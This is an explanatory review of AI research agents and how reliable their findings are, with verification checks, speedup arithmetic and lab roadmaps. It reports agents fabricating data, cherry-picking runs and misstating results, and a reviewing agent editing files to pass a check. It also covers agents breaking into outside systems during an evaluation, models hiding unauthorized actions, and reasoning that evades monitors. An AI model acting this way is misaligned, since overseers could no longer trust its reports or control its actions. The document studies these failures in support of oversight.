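Goodfire, a company whose interpretability researchers use agents every day, found them "biased toward optimism", as it explains in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Some mistake a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting 100% accuracy from code that is plainly broken. Others make up data when a blocked download keeps them from the real data. Agents also describe weak results as strong. Goodfire's example is an F1 score of 0.5 presented as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision P and recall R:

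F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the test items are positive, a rule that calls every item positive has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. A reader who doesn't know this baseline could mistake an F1 score of 0.5 for a modest success, although a rule that ignores the data scores higher.

Agents also leave out their weaker runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes Owen's InnovationEval study, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that the task's rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. If 20 runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score nearly two standard deviations above the mean.

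An agent can also overclaim a negative result. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had simulated. It had reached 100% on an earlier, easier version of the data. The agent considered whether its data might be unrealistically hard, but dismissed the idea for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

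Sometimes an agent's code doesn't do what its write-up describes. Tan's group found agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a network when their code didn't. One agent's "validation" of a circuit never ran the model and only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with. These shortcuts don't always make the results look better. Another agent tested its circuit for completing acronyms on only the first 20 examples, without mentioning it, and reported a score of 0.66. The score on the full dataset was 0.72.

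### How often it happens

Goodfire gives no frequencies, but three more recent studies do. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), from Tan's group, examined 30 interpretability projects. In ten, agents tried to replicate published findings, and in ten they investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. MechEvalAgent, an evaluation agent built on Claude Code, checked each project against a checklist three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three times.

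In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 papers from other sciences, such as quantum computing and materials science, in directions that scientists had proposed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged the resulting 135 papers for integrity, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues later counted which checks failed. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 machine learning repositories, each with an agent-written report.

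| Problem | Work examined | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Main results have no error bars or significance test | 20 agent interpretability projects | 100% of projects |
| Main results have no error bars or significance test | 10 human interpretability projects | 40% of projects |
| The code leaves out steps of the plan | All 30 interpretability projects | 23% of projects |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | All 30 interpretability projects | 23% of projects |
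| The paper's description doesn't match the code | 135 agent papers in the sciences | 52% of checks |
| A reported number doesn't trace to the recorded results | The same 135 papers | 38% of checks |
| The agent departed from the method it had stated in advance | The same 135 papers | 27% of checks |
| The comparison with a baseline isn't honest | The same 135 papers | 8% of checks |
| The agent reported results selectively | The same 135 papers | 5% of checks |
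| The code is inconsistent with the report | 96 agent machine learning repositories | 29% of repositories |

The low figures for baselines and selective reporting are probably underestimates, because a judge that reads an agent's files can't find a run the agent never saved. The 23% for missing steps also comes from a lenient test. Bai and colleagues compared the code with the final version of the plan, so an agent that changed its plan after seeing the data would pass.

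Overambitious plans may explain some of the missing work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per attempt and had a 33.3% rate of mismatch between plan and execution, while Codex planned 5.7 and had a rate of 20.5%.

Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity test. The failure rate was this high because one failed check was enough to fail a paper, and each paper had about 18 checks on average. Only about a fifth of all checks failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents never passed.

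Astra was therefore judging its own papers along with its competitors'. To see how much this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Opus passed 12 of them, whereas Astra had passed 6, but it still rated OpenAI's agents highest. So the ranking seems more trustworthy than the failure rates.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but the agent misreported what they measured. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. In interpretability, an agent studying how a model handles several languages made a similar mistake. It reported +0.13 as one neuron's average effect, but a human reviewer in Bai and colleagues' study found that the figure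 came from the translation task alone.

A reviewer can't reliably detect this kind of error by searching the agent's files for the number, because the number is usually there. That check missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

### Are people any better?

On Bai and colleagues' checklist, human projects passed 78.9% of the items, agents' replications 75.0% and agents' open-ended projects 75.7%. With ten projects in each group, a gap of three to four points is too small to mean much. Differences between the groups could also hide a larger gap, since the human projects were larger and some items penalize untidiness, such as repeated code or errors that the agent went on to fix. The clearest difference is that six of the ten human projects reported how uncertain their main results were, and none of the agents' projects did.

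Human researchers also publish claims without the code to support them. One paper on erasing concepts from language models reported results from probes and from tests against attacks, but its repository contained the code for neither. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) found a statistics paper that gave a setting its released code doesn't use. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that researchers tried to replicate 18 published studies of language models and could not fully reproduce any of those they could run. Human interpretability researchers also overgeneralise. For example, they called one attention head a "previous-token head" although it usually attended most to other tokens.

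Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research. He recommends testing each insight on an objective task, which would also help with findings written by agents.

Agents don't always overclaim. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed agents through two AI research projects and reviewed all their code and model calls. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people asked had expected them to cherry-pick. Agents working under a coordinating agent misreported results five times, and the coordinator caught every case before the final draft. The researchers had told the coordinator to double-check the others' work, which suggests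 that overclaiming depends partly on how people set up the agents, though two projects are too few to show how much.

### A standard for accepting a finding

Reading a report closely is not enough to check its findings. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items, but on only about 45% when Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code or let it read only the report. Researchers have separately proposed most of the checks below. Their order saves work, because testing a result on new data is pointless if the code doesn't produce it.

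1. State the claim with its scope, including the model, the inputs and the size of the effect. This catches conclusions that are broader than the results. Shen and colleagues begin each audit by recording every claim with its datasets, measures, settings and reported results. *From Prose to Properties* turns claims into tests that anyone can rerun, but warns that passing them doesn't certify the claim.

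2. Rerun the code from scratch. This catches numbers that the code doesn't produce. Bai and colleagues have a fresh session of the model redo the project from the plan and code, without the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. The new results must be within 5% of the originals. Someone also has to compare the code with the text, because 33 of Shen and colleagues' 96 repositories reproduced their numbers and 8 of those 33 were still inconsistent with their reports. In one repository, the code ran a different method from the one the agent had described.

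3. Predict what happens on inputs that the agent didn't use. This catches explanations that fit only the examples the agent saw, as well as results that depend on leaked test data, which affected 7 of the 96 repositories. Bai and colleagues require a finding to hold on new data and on a new model, but accept a single successful example of each.

4. Intervene on the network, and repeat the intervention on random components and on an untrained network. In one of Bai and colleagues' projects, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Its own results showed that switching off this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. The untrained network catches patterns that come from the text or the method, like the good label scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks. Bai and colleagues' checklist has no item for either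 control.

5. Compare the result with a simple baseline. This catches scores that sound good but aren't, like the F1 score of 0.5. Lee and colleagues' integrity test includes checks on baselines. For a claim that an interpretability tool reveals something about a model, the baseline should include just asking the model, which did at least as well as any tool when the models in *Pando* explained themselves truthfully.

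6. Test a rival explanation. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents looked for a way to tell particles apart by timing. Four of 15 defended their choice with physics that their own data contradicted. One of the agents had already rejected a false hint that the researchers planted, so it could weigh evidence against someone else's idea but not against its own. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes using agents mainly to try to prove hypotheses wrong.

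7. Disclose all runs, including the failures. This catches an agent that reports the best of many attempts. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, recommend that journals and conferences require the logs of the whole research process and all the code that the AI system wrote. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues for treating null results and failed replications as evidence in their own right. It also warns that one AI system may cite another's untested claim, and that the claim may later reappear as confirmation of itself.

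8. Have a person read the raw data. This catches errors that automatic reviewers miss or excuse. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts found 87 problems, and MechEvalAgent missed 20 of them, including the misreported +0.13. It also found 51 that the experts had missed, so it is worth using both. But MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, until the researchers tightened its instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, although it saw the same evidence as the human reviewers.

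### The standard applied to one agent's result

One of Bai and colleagues' agents set out to replicate the IOI circuit, which finishes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers often test such a circuit by measuring the gap between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one:

share retained = 100 × (average gap with the circuit alone) / (average gap in the whole model)

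A circuit that explains the behaviour should retain most of the gap, but the agent's circuit retained −4.2%. If the whole model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John", this circuit alone scores "John" about 0.13 points above "Mary". The agent still wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis it had received. Bai and colleagues suspect it may have remembered the published finding.

| Check | Result for the agent's project |
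|---|---|
| Claim stated with its scope | Fails, because the conclusion contradicts the recorded result |
| Code rerun from scratch | Unclear. The code includes all five steps of the plan, but the published evaluation of this project doesn't cover a rerun |
| Prediction on new inputs | Passes Bai and colleagues' version, which needs only one successful example |
| Intervention with controls | Fails. The agent tested the circuit and got a negative result, and the evaluation mentions no untrained network |
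| Simple baseline | Fails, because a circuit with no preference between the names would score 0% |
| Rival explanation | Nothing in the evaluation indicates a test. The agent chose its attention thresholds arbitrarily, so other thresholds might have picked out other components |
| All runs disclosed | Partly passes. The −4.2% is in the agent's files, but it reported no error bars |
| A person reads the raw data | Partly passes. The human expert called the justification insufficient, and MechEvalAgent identified the −4.2% |

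The pass on new inputs is misleading. The agent found the wrong circuit, but the hypothesis came from a published paper and is roughly right, so predictions based on it can still succeed. A stricter test would run the agent's own circuit on new sentences, where it would presumably fail again.

This kind of open contradiction seems to be rare. Bai and colleagues' published averages imply that only about one project in 30 had a conclusion that didn't match its recorded results. The more common problems, such as missing error bars, leave readers unable to tell whether the conclusion is right.

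### What conferences and journals require

Publication rules deal mainly with who is responsible for a paper. Since 2023, *Nature* has not accepted AI systems as authors and has asked researchers to document their use of language models. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model in their papers and held them responsible for the content. Neither rule requires the kind of evidence described in the eight checks.

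Large machine learning conferences ask all authors about statistical significance and reproducibility. But Luo and colleagues noted in 2025 that journals and conferences mostly evaluate the final paper and only occasionally its code. Their proposal to require full logs of AI-run research has not been adopted. Ordinary rules can stop an agent's paper for less important reasons, such as length. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

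Supporters of stricter rules for AI-generated work can point to the volume of papers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and reviewers rarely have time to run anyone's code. Agents could add many more papers, and copies of one agent may repeat the same mistake in all of them. Reviewers also know less about an agent than about a colleague, as Carlsmith argued about checking AI research in general. An agent can also save a complete log of its work with almost no effort, which a person can't.

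The main objection to a rule that applies only to AI-generated work is that people make many of the same errors. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since authors could hide their use of AI, and only those who disclosed it would face the extra checks. It would also treat all agents alike, although in Lee and colleagues' study most of one agent's papers passed and six agents never passed.

Automatic enforcement could also reject good work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in a paper to the experiments behind them. When it confirmed a number, it was right 92% of the time, but it could confirm only 23% of the results it checked. More than half of the results it couldn't confirm were properly supported, so a journal that rejected papers over unconfirmed numbers would mostly turn away sound results.

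It therefore makes more sense to apply the first six checks and the last to all research, and to require complete logs whenever an agent ran the experiments. Authors who hid their use of an agent would escape the logging rule, but they would still have to submit code that runs and results that hold up on new inputs.

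## Time saved once human review is counted

Rerunning an agent's code, testing its claim on new inputs and reading its raw data all take up a researcher's time. Net speedup takes those hours into account:

net speedup = T(human) / [ T(brief) + T(review) + p × T(redo) ]

T(human) is the time the task takes without AI, and p is the share of results that people must redo.

Suppose that with an agent, a 40-hour circuit analysis needs 2 hours of briefing and 10 of review, and that 30% of the time the researcher has to redo all of it by hand:

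40 / (2 + 10 + 0.3 × 40) = 40 / 24 ≈ 1.7

If the review takes 20 hours, the net speedup falls to 40/34, or 1.2. Even with the shorter review, an agent that never made a mistake would raise the speedup only to 3.3, because she would still spend 12 hours on the brief and the review.

### Errors that nobody catches

The formula counts only the errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose 30% of the agent's results are wrong but the researcher catches only half of the errors. She redoes 15% of the analyses, and the net speedup rises from 1.7 to 40/18, or 2.2, because her review got worse. If she skipped the review and accepted everything, she would measure a speedup of 20.

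A fairer formula adds the time that missed errors waste later. If a colleague builds on a wrong circuit, loses 100 hours, and has to redo the 40-hour analysis, each missed error adds 140 hours. If 15% of results are wrong but accepted, that averages 21 extra hours per analysis, and the net speedup falls to 40/39, or about 1. If nobody discovers the error, the lost time won't appear in anyone's records.

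People also miss errors in their own work, so the numerator should include the time lost to those errors. If 5% of the researcher's unaided analyses are wrong and each error wastes 140 hours, her average time rises from 40 hours to 47, and the net speedup is 1.2.

### What interpretability studies have measured

There may be no controlled study of how much time AI saves interpretability researchers. The main studies of interpretability agents measure the quality of the agents' answers, not how long people would need to produce or check them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes human circuit analysis as slow work for several researchers, and manual evaluation as a bottleneck, but doesn't report how many hours either takes.

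It does report that the agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of the six circuits. At a minute per call and its result, a person would need about 35 hours to read one run of all six circuits, or about six hours per circuit. The reviewer would still have to rerun anything that looked doubtful.

Most figures for labelling give its cost rather than the time it takes. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Writing one label took about three seconds on a single graphics processor. If a person takes ten minutes to write a label, the pipeline is nearly 200 times faster without human review, but at most five times faster if someone spends two minutes checking each label against its examples.

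### Trials with software developers

The closest controlled evidence comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

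The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, a net speedup factor of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The measured time included changes they made after a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing.

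The slowdown probably doesn't transfer well to interpretability. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made it harder for AI to help. Interpretability experiments often need only a modest amount of new code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. The AI tools in the study are also more than a year out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant, because a researcher who thinks an agent saved her a day could be wrong that it saved any time at all.

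In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task took.

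Interpretability researchers who use agents every day would probably be just as reluctant, and a trial would take more hours. At 40 hours per task, a trial with 246 tasks would take about 9,800 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work. METR's first trial was only just large enough to show an effect, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. A smaller trial might still be worthwhile if it used circuits with known answers, like those that Khan and colleagues used, because researchers could then count the errors that reviewers accepted as well as the hours spent.

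### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to reviewers when AI speeds up everyone else. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

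Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
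| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while volume tripled, so their number grew roughly ninefold. Output figures alone would not show these changes.

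AI-written changes that people did review also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong, Noei and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code in a study of 278,790 review conversations. The same paper cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all.

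Developers at the company didn't undo changes more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures miss many defects. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it had many new projects and no limit on its AI budget.

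This reassurance about quality doesn't apply to interpretability. Faulty code often fails a test or causes a problem that a customer sees, and then somebody reverts the change. Wrong labels rarely get noticed in these ways, so an interpretability team could stop reviewing most of its labels and see no rise in corrections.

### What AI companies and their staff report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work closer to alignment research. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excluded many of the hardest tasks to review.

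OpenAI counted interventions but didn't report how long they took. The 3.1 workdays of agent activity come to about 25 hours. If a researcher spent ten minutes checking each of those hours, checking would take up about half of her workday. OpenAI doesn't claim that research is speeding up as much as these figures suggest. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress.

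Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but this increase is similarly hard to interpret. Kwa (2026) infers from it that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes each line is as good and as concise as before, so his estimate is too high if agents write longer code for the same job. Others at METR, which published the analysis, disagree with him.

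Estimates from individual workers vary widely. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least ten times. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

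METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, which makes sense because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do well.

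| Evidence | Speed or output with AI (1 = no change) | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, trial in early 2025 | 0.84 | The hours of colleagues who reviewed the work |
| METR follow-up, returning programmers | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) | Tasks that people wouldn't do without AI |
| METR follow-up, new programmers | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | Tasks that people wouldn't do without AI |
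| He and colleagues, one company | 1.46 in pull requests | The extra load on reviewers |
| METR survey | 3 in speed, 1.4 to 2 in value | Any check on what people reported |
| METR transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | Work that people did without an agent |
| Kwa, Anthropic | More than 2 | Any change in the quality or length of code |

These figures all date from June 2026 or earlier, so they may understate the time current agents save. But none of them accounts for time lost to errors that a reviewer accepted, which would reduce the savings.

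### Why labels grow faster than understanding

Labelling is the most automated part of interpretability, and its output has grown by a factor of thousands. Another note by METR (2026) helps explain why this need not have produced much understanding. It separates three measures of what AI adds, which it calls uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people now do the work they would have done anyway. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they now choose to do would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is the gain in what their work is worth. If people divide their time sensibly, then:

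uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer who spends half her day on documents and half on code. If AI doubles her coding speed and she still spends half her day on each, the uplift is 1.33 on the tasks she did before AI and 1.5 on the tasks she does with it, so the gain in value must be close to both.

For labelling, the two limits are much further apart. Suppose a researcher spends five hours of a 40-hour week labelling 30 features by hand. If a pipeline takes over that work, the uplift on old tasks is 40/35, or 1.14. If she then spends the five hours running the pipeline on a million features, the uplift on new tasks is over 4,000, because labelling those by hand at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours. The gain in value could lie almost anywhere between 1.14 and 4,000, depending on how useful the other 999,970 labels are.

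METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time savings suggest. Labelling every feature looks much like one. Most labels never contribute to any finding, and some describe features that would not reappear if researchers trained the SAE again. Explaining a behaviour requires experiments on how features work together, because even a correct label describes only one feature.

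The labels have some value as an index, because a researcher can search them for features she would never have found by hand and then examine a few properly. This speeds up the search but not the examination.

### When AI can do the reviewing

Review time doesn't have to grow with the number of labels. A researcher can read a random sample of 400, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each, and then check only the labels her argument relies on. This works because most labels aren't used to support any claim. It doesn't work for an agent's report on a circuit, where every part may matter to the conclusion.

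For such reports, saving much more time means having AI do some of the reviewing. The safest checks to delegate are those with definite answers, such as rerunning code or comparing a circuit with random components, and a person can look at the outcome in minutes. It is riskier to delegate judgements about whether a conclusion goes too far or overlooks an obvious alternative.

The value of delegation depends on how many errors the AI reviewer misses and how much they cost. In Bai and colleagues' study, MechEvalAgent found 77% of the problems that human experts had found. Suppose an AI reviewer catches the same share of wrong results in the 40-hour example and cuts the researcher's own review from ten hours to three. She now redoes about 23% of the analyses:

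40 / (2 + 3 + 0.23 × 40) ≈ 2.8

This speedup looks much better than the 1.7 she got by reviewing everything herself, but about 7% of the results are now wrong and accepted. If each wrong result wastes 140 hours later, the net speedup drops back to 1.7, and delegating review has gained her nothing. If each wastes only the 40 hours needed to redo the analysis, the net speedup is about 2.4. Delegating review makes most sense for results that few people will build on.

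The 77% might also not hold for another agent or another kind of error. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may have the same weaknesses and approve the errors that matter most. A team could measure this by planting known errors in some reports and counting how many the reviewer catches, then repeating the test whenever either model changes. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, so people would still have to read some reports to learn what those look like.

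He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. An interpretability team could similarly allow unread labels into a searchable index but require a person to check any label or circuit that supports a published claim or a decision to release a model.

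## What laboratories planned and forecasters expected, against the record to 2026

From the start, the plan included having AI help review AI's research. In August 2022 OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' work, and it was already training models to help them. It set no date and said it didn't know when its models would be good enough to contribute. It also listed interpretability as an area in which it was underinvested. Later plans were more specific, and some had deadlines.

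### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on huge amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align its successors. To succeed, the team would also have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problems.

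Under this plan, the team had to check whether the automated researcher was aligned before relying on it. One set of automated tools would search the researcher's behaviour for problems, and another, automated interpretability, would search its internals. The team would then train some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirm that its tools detected the worst of them. OpenAI therefore needed automated interpretability to work before the handover. The tool it had was the labelling pipeline from earlier that year, in which GPT-4 wrote mostly poor labels for the neurons of a much smaller model.

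In a podcast interview that July, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. He sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments and looking at the results. The second included deciding which experiments to run and how to make progress on big questions such as interpretability. He expected the whole industry to automate the first group, which left his team to automate the second.

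The reason for aiming so high is that the remaining human work limits the speedup. If AI takes over a share s of the work and people do the rest at the old pace, then:

speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

At 99% this is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. But the formula leaves out review. If people spend a fraction r of the original time checking each automated task, it becomes:

speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s·r)

If r is 0.1, automating 99% of the work gives a speedup of about 9, and automating 99.9% gives about 10. Automating the extra 0.9% therefore adds little unless AI also does most of the checking, which is why OpenAI's plan depended so heavily on AI-assisted evaluation.

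Filan objected that even a small task like "look at the results and decide what to do next" requires a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that the system didn't need to pursue long-term goals. People could put the wider aims in its instructions and reward it when a proposed direction looked better than any they had thought of. That is probably enough to train a useful assistant, but it relies on people recognising a good research direction. Leike had said in the same interview that experts disagree a lot about which directions are most promising.

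The team never got far enough to test this. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated this amount. The promised amount was fixed, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have fallen to 4% if the company's total had grown fivefold.

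The plan's adversarial tests have done better than the rest of it, though mostly outside OpenAI. Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, has made deliberately misaligned models a standard test for auditing agents.

### From alignment researcher to research intern

OpenAI's next deadlines were for research in general. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The job title no longer included the word "alignment". An automated AI researcher could work on alignment, or only on making models more capable.

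On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No outside body seems to have checked this claim. The definition is easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify a success rate and "under human direction" allows a lot of help.

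OpenAI published more detail in November. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. So agents still failed at, or needed help with, about two thirds of the tasks that would fill a researcher's working day. Tasks that would take several days are presumably harder. The intern can do some of them, which fits OpenAI's definition, but it would probably fail at or need help with most.

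Agents have made the most progress on Leike's first group of tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more in the technical phases as the year went on, but they still rarely did high-level planning. In 2023, Leike predicted that the first group would be easier to automate than the second, which his team was supposed to automate.

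The 2022 plan also included a warning that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they weren't aligned. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The agents were good enough to do useful work before OpenAI could reliably control them, which is roughly the situation the warning described. The break-in doesn't show that they would sabotage alignment research.

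OpenAI's plans again include looking for problems inside models, but in another form. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside organisations. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own software to analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The 2023 plan was for this kind of inspection to be automatic and to come before the handover, but Goodfire's researchers are starting two months after OpenAI announced its intern.

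### Anthropic's long-term agenda and its deadline

Anthropic was slower to hand interpretability to models. Chris Olah, the co-founder who started its interpretability research, had early reservations about automating the work. The team used models to label and score features from 2023, but in 2025 it still labelled the features in its circuit diagrams by hand because it found human labels more reliable.

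In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The target isn't due yet, and a team of people with good tools could meet it without AI doing the detecting. The best evidence on how far there is to go comes from auditing games. Agents without the training data won these in at most 15% of attempts, and three of four human teams won. On these figures, detecting most problems reliably looks a long way off, at least for behaviour that a model conceals.

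On 3 December 2026 the interpretability team announced a change of direction. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

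Lindsey first explains why Anthropic needs the work urgently. Developers currently catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This may become less useful because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and interpretability is an obvious way to find out.

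This is a more modest kind of automation than the one in OpenAI's 2023 plan. A monitor that reads activations during deployment has to be automatic because no one could read them all, but once people have built it, it runs a fixed check and does no research. Investigating an incident is closer to research, but it starts from a known event, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian and Anthropic's researchers looked into it. The team has put off the open-ended part, which an automated researcher would have had to take over.

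The change came as Anthropic was moving people to safety work across the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI has also increased its human effort. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly through hiring. The companies might be adding people because AI has made each safety researcher more productive, or because AI can't yet do enough of the work. Either way, neither company is acting as if it could leave alignment research to its agents.

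### Google DeepMind's change of method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course earlier and gave clearer technical reasons. In 2025, after its negative results for sparse autoencoders, it moved towards what Nanda calls "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete problem in current models, use whichever method works, and check their understanding on an objective task.

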